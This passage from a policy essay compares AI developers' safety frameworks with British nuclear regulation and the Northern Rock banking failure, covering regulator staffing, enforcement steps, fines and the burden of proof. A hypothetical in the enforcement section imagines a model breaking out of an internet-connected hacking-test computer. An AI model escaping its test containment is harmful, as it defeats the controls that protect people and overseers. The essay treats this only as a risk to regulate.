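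Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks while SaferAI was grading them, and both made some commitments vaguer. This suggests that vagueness is not only a stage, since later versions would then usually be more precise. Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research had given doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, but the new version refers only to "historical rates". The new version covers more kinds of danger, but it replaces the names of three internal councils with an "appropriate governance function". xAI had promised outside tests of its safeguards, and now says only that it "may" give outsiders more information. Its final version, in August 2025, also left out the draft's specific capability thresholds, including the ones for hacking, which Grok 4 exceeded.

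Some of these changes could reflect learning, as Anthropic's trouble with its biology thresholds suggests. But neither Google DeepMind nor xAI gave a clear justification, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies had found a better approach or dropped a promise because it was inconvenient. A licence condition could require a written reason for every change, as California already does for material ones, and let the regulator reject changes that lack a good reason.

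How long the vagueness lasts probably depends on the subject. On governance, a company that copied the best provisions would score 75 per cent, while the median score is 20. Banks and nuclear operators have had independent risk officers and internal auditors for decades, so a regulator could require them of AI companies now. On risk analysis, copying the best provisions would yield only 39 per cent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods may not exist yet. A regulator will not learn from comparing frameworks how to measure the chance that a model helps someone make a weapon, or how to tell when a safeguard has reduced that chance enough.

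## Whether a regulator can judge adequacy

Words such as "adequate" and "sufficiently" bind an AI developer only if someone outside the company can decide what they require. That person must understand the technology well enough to notice when a confident argument is wrong. Britain's nuclear regulator employs several hundred people to do this, and no AI regulator yet has a comparable number.

### The people behind the nuclear licence

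ONR had 430 inspectors and 279 support staff at the end of 2024, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *The United Kingdom's Tenth National Report* (2026). That is about 12 inspectors for each of the 36 licensed sites, although some inspectors work on transport or new reactor designs. Total staff had fallen from 709 to 679 by March 2026.

Each ONR inspector belongs to a specialism, such as structural integrity or electrical engineering, and the head of that profession lends inspectors to the teams that oversee particular sites. Arguments about cracked graphite therefore go to an inspector who knows the material. ONR also checks each specialism against a list of the knowledge it needs, so that it can predict gaps before experts retire.

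ONR mostly recruits people who already have technical experience, and still trains them for 12 months. During that time they hold a "limited warrant", which excludes investigation and enforcement powers. They receive a full warrant only after a competence interview, and must requalify every five years. AI companies can release several models during the 12 months of training.

Inspectors check a sample of a safety case because nobody reads every page. Suppose a case makes 200 claims, five of them are wrong, and an inspector has time to check 20. If she chose them at random, she would have about a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one error. Inspectors do better than this because they choose the claims that matter most to safety and those where past cases have gone wrong. Choosing well therefore depends on experience, and an AI regulator would have little at first.

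ONR also varies how closely it watches each site. It moved the Hartlepool power station to "enhanced" attention in March 2025, partly because of the number of incidents and the way the station produced its safety cases. It later raised the level to "significantly enhanced", according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). ONR returned Devonport dockyard to routine attention in the same year.

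Licensees pay almost all of ONR's costs. ONR charges them for the hours its staff spend on each site, and the government covers only about 5 per cent. ONR spent £103.8 million in 2023/24. If eight AI developers shared a bill of that size equally, each would pay about £12 million a year after the government's share, a small fraction of what they spend on computers.

The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), an independent review commissioned by the government, explains that ONR can charge licensees for research and staff training only when the work relates to a technology it already regulates. This weakness would matter more for AI, because a regulator with the same rule might be unable to pay anyone to study a new kind of model until it arrived. ONR is now reviewing its funding.

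ONR has already had to think about AI because nuclear companies want to use it. It ran a trial with the Environment Agency in which regulators and companies worked through possible uses, such as simulating how a reactor behaves. They found little relevant good practice to guide them, and their recommendations were sensible but general. For example, they recommended that companies introduce AI systems in phases and assume that existing training data is no longer good enough when a system moves to a new job. ONR has 430 inspectors, but with few earlier cases to compare, it still had to fall back on caution.

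### The offices that watch AI developers

The staff figures below for the AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office date from 2025, and both bodies have probably grown since.

| Body | People | Power over a developer's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ONR | 430 inspectors | Can refuse or revoke a licence and stop operations |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff, covering the whole AI Act and much of EU AI policy | The Commission can demand changes, or restrict or withdraw a model |
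| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | More than 100 technical staff | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | A small team inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology | None |
| New York's DIGIT | First full-time employee hired in September 2026 | Can make rules on reporting, but cannot reject a framework |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Emergency planners, who receive incident reports and risk summaries | None |

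The Commission is the only body overseeing AI developers that has real power over safeguards. But only one of the several units in its AI Office specialises in the safety of the most powerful models, so far fewer than 125 people there can judge a safety argument.

AISI has more relevant expertise than most other AI bodies, and its published tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models show that it can find things out for itself. But it gets access to a model only if the developer agrees. Britain's Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, inside the Ministry of Defence, is in a slightly similar position. It inspects in the same way as ONR but has no legal powers. It can raise concerns and take them to senior officials, who may overrule it. In 2025 it had filled only 28 of its 34 posts, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce.

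If Parliament gave AISI legal powers, AISI would have both expertise and authority, but companies might become less open with it. An engineer who now shows AISI an embarrassing result would have more reason to call a lawyer first. The nuclear industry kept its peer reviews separate from punishment for the same reason. A law that compels disclosure would partly make up for the lost openness, but inspectors can only demand documents they suspect exist.

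In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) proposes that the US Congress create an agency with power to investigate companies, make rules, impose penalties and issue emergency orders against catastrophic threats. He suggests five members, because a group deliberates more than a single head does. He is unsure whether the agency should license developers or charge them for its costs, the two features that ONR depends on most. He calls his notes preliminary, and they don't cover how the commission would find its experts.

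### Why nuclear regulators had a head start

Schuett and colleagues see an early lead in expertise among nuclear regulators, which came from the wartime bomb programme. After the Second World War, the US Atomic Energy Commission took over the laboratories, factories and scientists that had built the bomb. Private companies could not own a reactor until Congress changed the law in 1954. By the time electricity companies began to apply for permits, the Commission had designed reactors, run them and seen them fail. The first large American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, used a design that grew out of the navy's work on ships.

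Companies built the frontier AI models, and officials usually see a model when it is nearly finished. A regulator can narrow this gap in knowledge by hiring from the companies, but its staff will still lack daily experience of training the newest models.

The Atomic Energy Commission's superior expertise did not make it a good judge, however, because it had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. Critics accused it of neglecting safety for the sake of growth, and in 1974 Congress split it up and gave the regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A regulator needs independence as well as expertise, and a government that hopes AI will bring economic growth may find independence just as hard to provide.

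### Northern Rock

The best-known failure of supervision by judgement is the collapse of Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, in 2007. Its regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), had eleven short principles for the firms it oversaw, including requirements to have "adequate risk management systems" and maintain "adequate financial resources". The FSA also had thousands of pages of detailed rules, but in the years before the crisis it deliberately relied more on the principles and left firms to decide how to meet them.

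Northern Rock grew fast by borrowing from other financial institutions instead of its own savers. Savers' deposits supplied more than 60 per cent of its funding in 1997 and less than a quarter by the end of 2006. The bank assumed it could always borrow somewhere. In August 2007 lenders around the world stopped trusting mortgage debt, and Northern Rock lost all its main sources of borrowing at once. News of an emergency loan from the Bank of England came out on 13 September, and customers queued for days to withdraw their money. The government nationalised the bank the following February.

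The FSA classed Northern Rock as a firm whose failure would do serious damage, and it had the power to intervene. But it scheduled full assessments of the bank three years apart, the longest gap it allowed, and did not give the bank a programme for addressing its risks. Its procedures did not require supervisors to include a developed financial analysis in assessment papers.

In June 2007 the UK's Financial Services Authority allowed Northern Rock to use its own risk models to work out how much capital it needed. The models produced a lower figure, and in July the bank announced a 30 per cent increase in its interim dividend. Seven weeks later it needed rescuing. An AI regulator that accepted a developer's own tests as proof of safety could make the same mistake, particularly if none of its staff could design a harder test.

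In March 2008 the FSA's internal auditors reported that supervisors had not pressed the bank's managers about the weakness of its business model, senior staff had not checked the quality of the supervision, too few people worked on the bank, and the FSA had not made proper use of information it already had. The auditors considered the case extreme and did not blame the principles themselves.

A 2009 review by Lord Turner, chairman of the UK's Financial Services Authority, concluded that its supervisors had focused on whether banks had the right systems and committees, and had paid too little attention to whether their business made sense. The same could easily happen with AI safety frameworks, because an inspector can confirm that a developer has a risk committee and a written policy without asking whether the model is dangerous.

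Defenders of goal-setting can reasonably reply that the FSA hardly used its judgement on Northern Rock, so the case is little evidence of how good that judgement would have been. But supervisors with discretion can choose not to use it, and a vague duty makes their inaction hard to spot. If a fixed rule had required the bank to hold enough cash to survive 30 days without new borrowing, a junior official could have noticed a breach. Regulators around the world adopted roughly that rule after the crisis. Britain also kept the FSA's principles, and the requirement for adequate financial resources still applies, although Parliament replaced the FSA with two new regulators in 2013.

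### Too much discretion

Companies more often complain that a regulator with wide discretion is unpredictable. Schuett and colleagues accept that broad principles can lead to biased or arbitrary decisions, because officials decide case by case and may treat companies differently.

The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce heard this complaint and several others about British nuclear regulation. Officials within the same regulator appeared to reach inconsistent decisions. Companies rarely challenged inspectors because they feared for their reputation and a dispute could cause expensive delays. To win approval at the first attempt, some proposed more protection than the law required. An inspector might then treat that extra protection as good practice and expect it from the next company. The Taskforce calls this a ratchet, in which standards keep rising without anyone deciding that they should.

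These responses, about 30 per cent of the total, came mostly from the civil nuclear industry, which would gain from lighter regulation. Respondents also praised the system as well established and predictable, and described British regulators as experts whose approval carries weight abroad. So the inconsistency is probably real but limited. It might also do less to make AI developers overly cautious, since they compete to release models quickly and have more reason to argue with an inspector.

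The US government's moves against Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June 2026 are a much stronger example of unpredictable judgement because, according to critics, the administration never specified its criteria. Without stated criteria, a company cannot show that officials misapplied the standard or tell whether a rival would be treated the same way.

The officials may have been right about the danger, but without published reasons outsiders cannot check whether they were. Amodei, whose company had to switch off two of its models, still favoured a federal agency with the power to block releases afterwards. This suggests that he objects less to officials making such judgements than to the lack of a settled procedure for making them.

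ONR limits its own discretion in ways that an AI regulator could copy. It publishes the guides its inspectors use and summaries of their inspections, and companies that disagree with a decision can ask for an internal review. Companies still cannot know exactly what will pass, but an inspector who departs from the published guidance has to explain why. The Taskforce noted that, in practice, developers use the guides to write their own safety arguments. Publishing such guidance therefore makes a regime more prescriptive as well as more predictable.

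Political independence is harder to secure. Sunstein would prefer his commission to be independent of the president, but doubts that the Supreme Court would now allow it. He suggests that the president could instead publicly promise not to dismiss members without good cause, though nobody could enforce the promise.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some proposed remedies would move people closer to the models. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, the news agency ANI reported.

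An evaluator inside the company could see a model during training and testing, when most release rules don't yet apply, and might have noticed the Hugging Face breach before Hugging Face did. Placing five evaluators at each of eight developers would need only 40 people, less than a tenth of the number of inspectors at ONR.

The companies' pledges do not give evaluators a regulator's authority. An evaluator who thinks a safeguard is inadequate can tell the company, but the company may disagree and release the model anyway. It also matters who chooses and pays the evaluators, and whether they may publish what they find. Most of these objections would disappear if the evaluators reported to a public regulator with the power to stop a release.

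American regulators have long used resident inspectors, with mixed results. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant, because inspectors who work alongside plant staff for years tend to become friends with them. Bank supervisors have had more trouble. In 2012 traders at JPMorgan's London office lost about $6 billion, although roughly 110 government examiners worked inside the bank. According to press reports, none of them was assigned to the unit that made the trades. An evaluator in an AI company's main office could similarly miss the work of a research team on another floor.

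### Secondments and pay

ONR lends staff to nuclear companies and foreign regulators and takes some of theirs in return. It also sponsors graduates who spend two years moving around the industry, and since 2021 it has turned 54 people with skills from other sectors into full inspectors. An AI regulator could borrow engineers from developers in the same way to learn how the newest models work.

Secondments create a greater conflict of interest in AI. An engineer on loan from OpenAI might have to judge his own colleagues' work, or read a competitor's secrets, while owning OpenAI shares worth millions. The regulator could make him sell the shares and keep him off work that involves OpenAI or its competitors' secrets. But there are so few frontier developers that this restriction would exclude him from much of the useful work.

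Pay is easier to fix. The median ONR employee received £87,184 in 2025/26, and only 6.1 per cent of staff left during the year. ONR says it also makes special payments to keep people with rare skills. AISI has gone further, advertising jobs in 2025 at up to £145,000, more than half of it an allowance on top of the normal civil service salary. It hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to lead its research. Leading AI companies can pay senior researchers several times as much, so AISI also relies on people who want to do public service or to see models from every company.

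A levy on developers could close much of the gap. To use invented figures, 100 specialists at £500,000 each would cost £50 million a year, or £6.25 million for each of eight developers. The larger obstacle would be political, because ministers would have to defend salaries well above the prime minister's.

Good pay does not guarantee good supervision. The FSA charged fees to the firms it regulated and set its own salaries outside the civil service scales, but it still put too few people on Northern Rock.

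## Enforcing a duty of adequacy against very rich companies

An inspector who finds a company's arrangements inadequate still has to get the company to change them. ONR does this in steps, from a conversation up to a criminal trial, and most of the steps make it clearer what the vague duty requires. American AI laws offer little between requiring a company to publish a document and suing it for money, and the sums are small for the companies involved.

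### From advice to prosecution

Suppose an inspector thinks a power station is training its control room staff badly. The licence requires "adequate arrangements" for training. According to ONR's *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)*, she can start with advice, telling the company what is wrong and why it matters. If the problem is more serious, or the advice has no effect, she can send an enforcement letter that names the legal duty and gives a date for compliance. Ignoring the letter is not an offence, but it will probably lead to stronger enforcement.

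The next step is an improvement notice, which an inspector can serve if she believes the company is breaking the law and is likely to continue or do it again. A schedule to the notice normally sets out the remedy, such as 40 hours a year in a simulator for each operator. ONR can also use its licence powers to issue a direction, which has a similar effect. Failing to comply with a notice is itself an offence, so a prosecutor has to prove only that the operators did not get their 40 hours, which is much easier than proving that the training was inadequate.

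A company can appeal against an improvement notice to an employment tribunal within 21 days, and the appeal suspends the notice until the tribunal decides. An appeal does not automatically suspend a prohibition notice, which stops dangerous work at once. Under licence condition 31, ONR can also order a licensee to shut down a plant.

ONR brings its own prosecutions in England and Wales, but in Scotland it has to persuade the public prosecutor to bring them. A prosecution must have a realistic prospect of conviction and be in the public interest. An earlier edition of *ONR Enforcement Management Model* (Foy, 2018), issued when Foy was chief nuclear inspector, lists when ONR would normally prosecute. The list includes a death caused by a breach, reckless disregard of the rules, repeated breaches that create significant risk, false information and failure to comply with a notice.

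### Weaker action for vaguer duties

ONR gives its inspectors a grid for choosing where to start with enforcement. The inspector first rates the risk, based on how bad the consequences could be and how far the controls have failed. She then rates how clearly the law or published guidance told the company what to do. A "defined" standard leaves the company no choice, such as the rule that a nuclear safety committee must have seven members. An "established" standard sets a goal that published good practice explains, and ONR puts "adequate arrangements" in this category. An "interpretive" standard rests on practice that is widely accepted but mostly unpublished.

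| Risk | Defined | Established | Interpretive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Notice or direction; consider prosecution | Notice or direction; consider prosecution | Notice or direction |
| Substantial | Notice or direction | Letter | Letter |
| Moderate | Letter | Advice | Advice |
| Nominal | Advice | No action | No action |

Unless the risk is extreme, ONR responds more mildly to a breach of a goal-setting duty than to an equally risky breach of a fixed rule. It considers this fair because a company that ignores a well-known standard is more to blame than one that had little guidance.

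If an AI regulator copied this grid, its first response to a breach would depend partly on how the law was written. Suppose a developer leaves a computer used for hacking tests connected to the internet, although some of its other controls still work. A breakout could do serious harm, so the risk is substantial. The inspector would start with a notice if the law banned internet connections during such tests, but with a letter if it required only adequate arrangements. Much of AI safety has no settled, published practice, so many breaches would fall into the last column, where even extreme risk does not by itself prompt the inspector to consider prosecution.

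Inspectors can depart from the grid. A company's poor record can make the response stricter, and the public interest can make it stricter or more lenient. A manager who wants to do less than the grid suggests must justify this in writing, and a senior specialist then checks the reasons. An AI regulator under political pressure would need a similar safeguard.

### Who has to prove what

At trial, relevant good practice is evidence of what the company should have done. If the prosecution proves that the company did not follow a relevant Approved Code of Practice, the court treats the duty as broken unless the company shows that it met the duty in some other way.

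Section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* helps the prosecution most. When a company is accused of failing to do something "so far as is reasonably practicable", the prosecution has to show that the company exposed people to a risk. The company must then convince the court that, more likely than not, doing more was not reasonably practicable.

Section 40 of the UK's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires the accused to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more, a burden governments rarely put on someone accused of a crime. When an MP asked for the rule to be reversed in 1975, the minister Harold Walker refused, saying that defendants would already have considered what was practicable because the duty required them to (Hansard, 1975). In 2002 the Court of Appeal held that section 40 was compatible with the presumption of innocence, partly because the company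 usually knows the relevant facts.

That reasoning fits AI very well, because a developer knows what a safeguard would cost, how much it would slow the model down and which alternatives its engineers rejected, while a regulator mostly doesn't. With the burden of proof reversed, a developer claiming a safeguard was impracticable would have to produce the evidence itself, so its superior knowledge would help it less.

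However, section 40 covers only duties that refer to what is practicable. A duty to make "adequate arrangements" does not mention practicability, so on the section's wording the prosecution has to prove inadequacy beyond reasonable doubt. A legislature that copied the nuclear licence conditions into an AI law would get the reversed burden only if it also wrote "reasonably practicable" into the duty or extended the reversed burden to "adequate".

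### The Sellafield prosecution

Sellafield, in Cumbria, stores more radioactive waste than any other nuclear site in the world. In October 2024 a London magistrates' court fined the state-owned company that runs it £332,500 for poor cyber security between 2019 and 2023, with £53,253.20 in costs. ONR's *Sellafield Ltd fined £332,500 for cyber security shortfalls* (2024) lists the three offences, to which the company had pleaded guilty in June:

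- failing to ensure "adequate protection" of sensitive nuclear information on its network
- failing to arrange annual checks of its operational technology, the computers that control equipment, by an authorised tester
- failing to arrange the same annual checks of its ordinary computers.

ONR charged all three as failures to comply with the company's own approved security plan. It prosecuted under the Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003, not under a licence condition or the Health and Safety at Work Act. Under these regulations a company writes a security plan, ONR approves it, and the company must then follow it.

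The second and third charges needed almost no judgement, because a tester either came that year or did not. The first charge would have been harder to prove at trial because it includes the word "adequate", but the guilty plea meant that nobody had to argue about its meaning. Sellafield's lawyers told the court that the company had cyber security systems but that staff had not sufficiently followed them, according to HSToday. Klappholz reported in *A "disaster waiting to happen"* that the defence accused the prosecution of exaggerating the failings and denied that cost-cutting was to blame.

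The case supports goal-setting regulation in one respect. The company wrote the plan, and its own words became enforceable rules that were easy to apply. But they became enforceable only because ONR had approved the plan.

The case also shows how slow the process is. ONR had known about the failings for a long time, and the company did not respond effectively to its interventions and guidance. Martin reports in *Sellafield, UK’s largest nuclear site, fined £330,000 for cybersecurity failings* that the company had assured ONR that the annual checks had taken place. This was the first prosecution under regulations that were more than 20 years old. The sentence came five years after the offences began, and an AI developer could release a dozen models in that time.

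The court also had reasons to keep the fine down. There was no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses, and the judge took account of the guilty plea and the company's public funding, as NucNet reported. Sellafield Ltd has paid larger fines for injuries to single workers. It was fined £400,000 after a man fell from a scaffolding ladder (ONR, 2023) and £380,000 after a worker punctured his hand and took in plutonium (ONR, 2019). Yet an inspector had warned in 2023 that the site might need up to 18 months to restore normal computer operations after a successful ransomware attack. Courts that punish mainly actual harm will impose small fines for near misses, even though a near miss is the best time to catch a failure that could cause a disaster.

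In an earlier case, *R v Sellafield Limited* (2014), the Court of Appeal considered how a company's size should affect its fine. Sellafield Ltd had failed to calibrate its waste monitors, so they passed five bags of radioactive waste as ordinary rubbish, and four went to landfill. Nobody was hurt. The company appealed against a fine of £700,000 and lost. The judges wrote that a fine must bring the message home to a company's directors and shareholders. When a company's turnover exceeds £1 billion, a court has to look closely at its profits and at what it pays its directors.

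The company's turnover at the time was £1.6 billion, so £700,000 was about 0.04 per cent of it, or just under four hours' worth. The cyber security fine equals less than two hours of that older turnover.

### What the AI laws can cost a developer

A very successful developer might take in $65 billion a year, or about $124,000 a minute. The table shows how long it would take such a company to bring in revenue equal to the maximum penalty under each law.

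| Law | Maximum penalty | Who acts | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney General sues | 8 minutes |
| New York, RAISE Act (final version) | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Attorney General sues | 8 minutes, then 24 |
| New York, RAISE Act (as passed in June 2025) | $10 million, then $30 million | Attorney General would have sued | 81 minutes, then 4 hours |
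| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission imposes the fine | 11 days |

In Illinois, too, only the Attorney General can act.

At 3 per cent, the EU's maximum would be $1.95 billion, nearly 2,000 times California's. But the EU uses turnover in the previous financial year, while companies usually quote a "run rate", which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A developer with a run rate of $65 billion and turnover of $20 billion last year would face a maximum of $600 million. The American maximums apply to each violation, so fines for several broken promises could add up, though it is unclear how a court would count violations. A developer that spends all its revenue on computers makes no profit, so even a modest fine may be a burden. Bad publicity or a lawsuit from victims could cost far more than the penalty.

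A company deciding whether to break the law would compare the fine with the gain. Suppose a company that earns $1.25 billion a week can release a model two weeks early by skipping a safeguard, and the new model adds 5 per cent to its revenue during that time. The early release is then worth about $125 million. If the company has a 1 in 10 chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed $1.25 billion to make the early release unprofitable. A $1 million penalty would have almost no effect. The EU's maximum fine would be high enough if calculated on a turnover of $65 billion, but not on $20 billion. The 5 per cent and the 1 in 10 are invented, and most executives don't decide whether to obey the law purely by comparing fines with gains. But a $1 million penalty gives staff who want to keep the safeguard little help in arguing with colleagues who want to release early.

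There is hardly any record of enforcement so far. The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until January 2027. The Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August 2026, and OpenAI has since sent it an incident report. SB 53 came closest to being tested in February 2026, when the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work by themselves for long periods, and called its own wording ambiguous. The dispute apparently never reached a court.

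### What a rich defendant can do

The first option is to argue about what the words mean, as OpenAI did in its reply. A company accused of having inadequate safeguards has more room to do this than one accused of breaking its own framework. Relevant good practice is little help to a prosecutor because almost every frontier model is novel. The company can call its own engineers as witnesses and hire many of the independent experts. A developer with $65 billion of annual revenue takes in as much every 18 hours as ONR spends in a year, roughly $136 million.

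Regulators can back down before a case starts. The public inquiry into a 2004 explosion that killed nine people at a Glasgow plastics factory considered how the Health and Safety Executive should deal with owners who resist. It concluded that a regulator may change its mind if the owner proposes something equally good, but must not abandon a position it still believes in just because the owner might win an appeal. Foy passes this conclusion on to ONR's inspectors.

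In the United States, a company can also argue that a law is unconstitutionally vague. A law must give fair notice of what it forbids and must not leave officials free to enforce it arbitrarily. Courts apply this test less strictly when a law regulates business and carries only civil penalties, partly because companies can get legal advice or ask the regulator what the law means.

An American data security case suggests how a duty of adequacy might fare in court. Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's computers three times in 2008 and 2009, and the Federal Trade Commission sued the group under an old law against "unfair" business practices. Wyndham argued that nobody had told it what level of security the law required. In 2015 an appeals court rejected this argument, noting that the Commission had published a guide to good security and had already brought cases against other companies.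 A regulator that publishes guidance on good practice is therefore in a much stronger position, even if companies do not have to follow it.

In the second case, the Commission had ordered LabMD, a medical testing company, to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. In 2018 a different appeals court threw out the order because it did not tell the company to do or stop doing anything specific, so a judge could not tell whether the company had obeyed. American courts might therefore accept a broad duty and still refuse to enforce an order that only repeats it. The regulator's order would have to set out the particular steps that "adequate" requires, as an inspector does in the schedule to an improvement notice.

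SB 53 is harder to challenge as vague because it sets no standard for safeguards. A developer might instead claim that being forced to publish a framework violates its right to free speech. In 2024 X Corp (formerly Twitter) used that argument to block parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define hate speech.

A company can also threaten to leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then withdrew the threat within days. Unlike a nuclear operator, which cannot move its reactor, an AI developer can move its staff and computers. But the EU's law applies to any company that sells a model there, so to escape it a developer would also have to give up its European customers. A single American state has less bargaining power, although few developers would willingly leave California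 or New York.

### Which counters work

Reversing the burden of proof would deal with much of the trouble over expert witnesses, and it costs the state nothing. But it helps only once a case reaches court, and it would fit less easily into American law, where the government normally has to prove its case.

Fines based on turnover get a rich company's attention, but they give it a reason to fight them in court for years. The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for using rebates to shut out a competitor. Intel appealed, and a court cancelled the fine in 2022. A developer could replace its models many times during such a case. A smaller penalty that grows every day until the company complies might work better than a single large one.

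Personal liability affects people who would not notice a fine on their company. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act, a director commits an offence if the company broke the law with the director's consent or connivance, or because of the director's neglect. The penalty can include prison. ONR has to prove the company's breach and then link it to the director. That link is easier to prove in a small firm, where the owner may have given the order himself, than in a company with thousands of staff and several safety committees. Personal liability might still work well for a narrow duty, such as requiring a named executive to sign each safety case and answer for any false statement in it. The California, New York and EU laws penalise only the company for a bad framework.

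Charging a company with breaking its own document worked against Sellafield. Because the company chose the words, this approach also largely removes the complaint that it lacked fair notice. But unless a regulator has to approve the document, as ONR had to approve Sellafield's, the threat of prosecution probably leads companies to write vaguer frameworks.

A regulator's strongest power over a very rich company is control of its permission to operate. A company that loses its nuclear licence can no longer run its reactor, but ONR would hardly ever go that far. It could not simply shut Sellafield, for example, because somebody has to look after the waste. A more practical power is to withhold consent for the next stage of a project, which Foy calls the ultimate enforcement action when a company is seeking permission. ONR can do this without proving a crime, and the company loses money every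 day until it convinces the inspectors.

For an AI developer, that cost grows with its revenue without any formula in the law. In the example above, holding back a model for two weeks costs the company the same $125 million it would have gained by releasing early. The company also has much less reason to drag out a court case, because waiting hurts it instead of the regulator. It could ask a judge to review the decision, but British judges mostly consider whether a regulator acted lawfully and reasonably, and leave technical judgements to the regulator's experts.

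The same features make the power dangerous if misused. An inspector who is wrong, or a minister who dislikes a company, could impose a loss of $125 million without proving anything. Published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal would reduce that risk. The regulator would also need government support, because a developer whose launch is on hold will probably lobby ministers before it turns to its lawyers.

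## How much paperwork goal-setting produces

The 36 conditions of a British nuclear licence fit into a short handbook, but the safety cases, environmental assessments and planning applications for one project often run to tens of thousands of pages. A company that loses money every day it waits for a regulator's consent will try to answer each question before an inspector asks it. If a licence had the same effect on AI developers, their safety staff might spend more time describing safeguards than building them.

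### Why few rules can mean many documents

If a rule requires a door that holds back fire for an hour, the company buys one and files the certificate. Under a duty to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), it may have to explain how likely a fire is in that room, why it didn't choose a two-hour door, and why it didn't add sprinklers. It can answer most questions about doors by citing good practice, but a new reactor design raises hundreds of questions that good practice doesn't cover.

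A cautious company also argues points that nobody has raised. Suppose, with invented figures, that an extra chapter of a safety case costs £50,000. Without it, an inspector might ask about the subject and delay the project for three weeks, at £1 million a day. The delay would cost £21 million, so the chapter is worth writing if the chance of the question is more than about 1 in 400. The company can make the same calculation for a hundred other chapters, so the safety case grows even though each decision is reasonable.

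A padded safety case is harder to check. The inspector in the earlier example, who checked 20 random claims out of 200, had a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one of five errors. If the company adds 800 correct claims and she still checks 20, her chance falls to about 10 per cent. A real inspector would look for the most important claims first, but padding makes those harder to find too.

Fixed rules also produce paperwork, though the government writes more of it. In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose rules are more detailed than Britain's, published a 553-page proposal to loosen some of them, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. A company whose plant doesn't fit a rule has to apply for an exemption, a process the Commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, called "inefficient" and "not predictable".

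### The Nuclear Regulatory Review

The fullest account of the British problem comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, chaired by the economist John Fingleton. Its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) reported that safety cases had become so long and technical that people could no longer pick out what mattered. Companies and regulators hired consultants to cope with them, and the consultants had little reason to make anything simpler.

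Fingleton's best evidence is a set of case studies. The reactor design Hitachi-GE brought to Britain had its spent fuel pool high in the building, as is normal for the type. Some inspectors objected, citing a 30-centimetre limit on lifting at Sizewell B, which is a different kind of reactor. One alternative was a ramp that needed a 230-metre structure. ONR accepted the original design after a lot of time and expense. Hitachi-GE also added air filters that cut emissions by the equivalent of one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

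Arguing with the regulator can save money and time. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months on one programme by persuading its regulators to accept less earthquake protection for a new building.

The evidence on the length of safety cases is weaker. Fingleton gives no figures for how much they have grown, and he did not identify who told him what, so that people could speak openly. Many of these people worked for companies that would gain from lighter regulation, and the government had asked him to find ways to build faster.

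The most striking figures come from environmental regulation, which Fingleton describes as mostly prescriptive, so they are weak evidence about goal-setting. The Adam Smith Institute's *Britain invented nuclear power. Why did it forget how to build it?* puts the environmental assessment for the Sizewell C power station at 44,260 pages. At Hinkley Point C, the developer has spent £700 million on protecting fish. By its own modelling, this will save one salmon about every twelve years and several hundred smaller fish a year.

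One fixed test in nuclear planning saves a lot of argument. The developer adds up how many people live within 30 kilometres of a proposed reactor, gives more weight to those living closest, and compares the result with set limits. A site either passes or fails, as Stephenson Harwood's *Too Close To Home* (2026) explains. But Fingleton complains that the test assumes older types of reactor and has ruled out suitable sites for newer ones.

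Fingleton wanted to keep goal-setting. He thought the framework for judging risk could be "highly effective" if people applied it sensibly, and he praised the industry's safety record. In his view, companies and inspectors had focused on the "as low as" in ALARP and neglected the "reasonably practicable". The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, would scrap ALARP altogether.

### How guidance becomes a rule

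ONR inspectors stop asking for improvements once the dose to a person living nearby is down to 0.02 millisieverts a year, a figure that shows how advice can become a rule. It is based on the assumptions that a 1 in a million chance of death each year is broadly acceptable and that each sievert of radiation adds 5 per cent to a person's risk of fatal cancer. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, almost all of it from natural sources and medical procedures, and one transatlantic flight adds about 0.08.

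The 0.02 figure was not a legal requirement, but it was described in ONR's guidance as an "objective" and linked to modern standards, so companies designed their plants to achieve it. Regulators lowered the dose targets in the 2006 revision of the guidance because average doses in the industry had fallen, although their estimates of the risk had hardly changed. Companies that did better than the law required had in effect tightened the standard for everyone.

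A company may depart from guidance but must justify doing so. On the invented figures above, a company that sees a 1 in 10 chance of a three-week delay would pay up to £2.1 million to follow advice it considers pointless. Inspectors then see every company following the advice and come to expect it. Some people in the industry mistakenly call relevant good practice "regulatory good practice".

Companies may never find out what an inspector would have accepted. One told Fingleton's team that it had decided against modular manufacturing, which could have saved substantial time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would not like it. The regulator said that nobody had asked. Parliament never debated an unwritten rule of this kind, and a company can hardly challenge it in court because no official has ordered anything.

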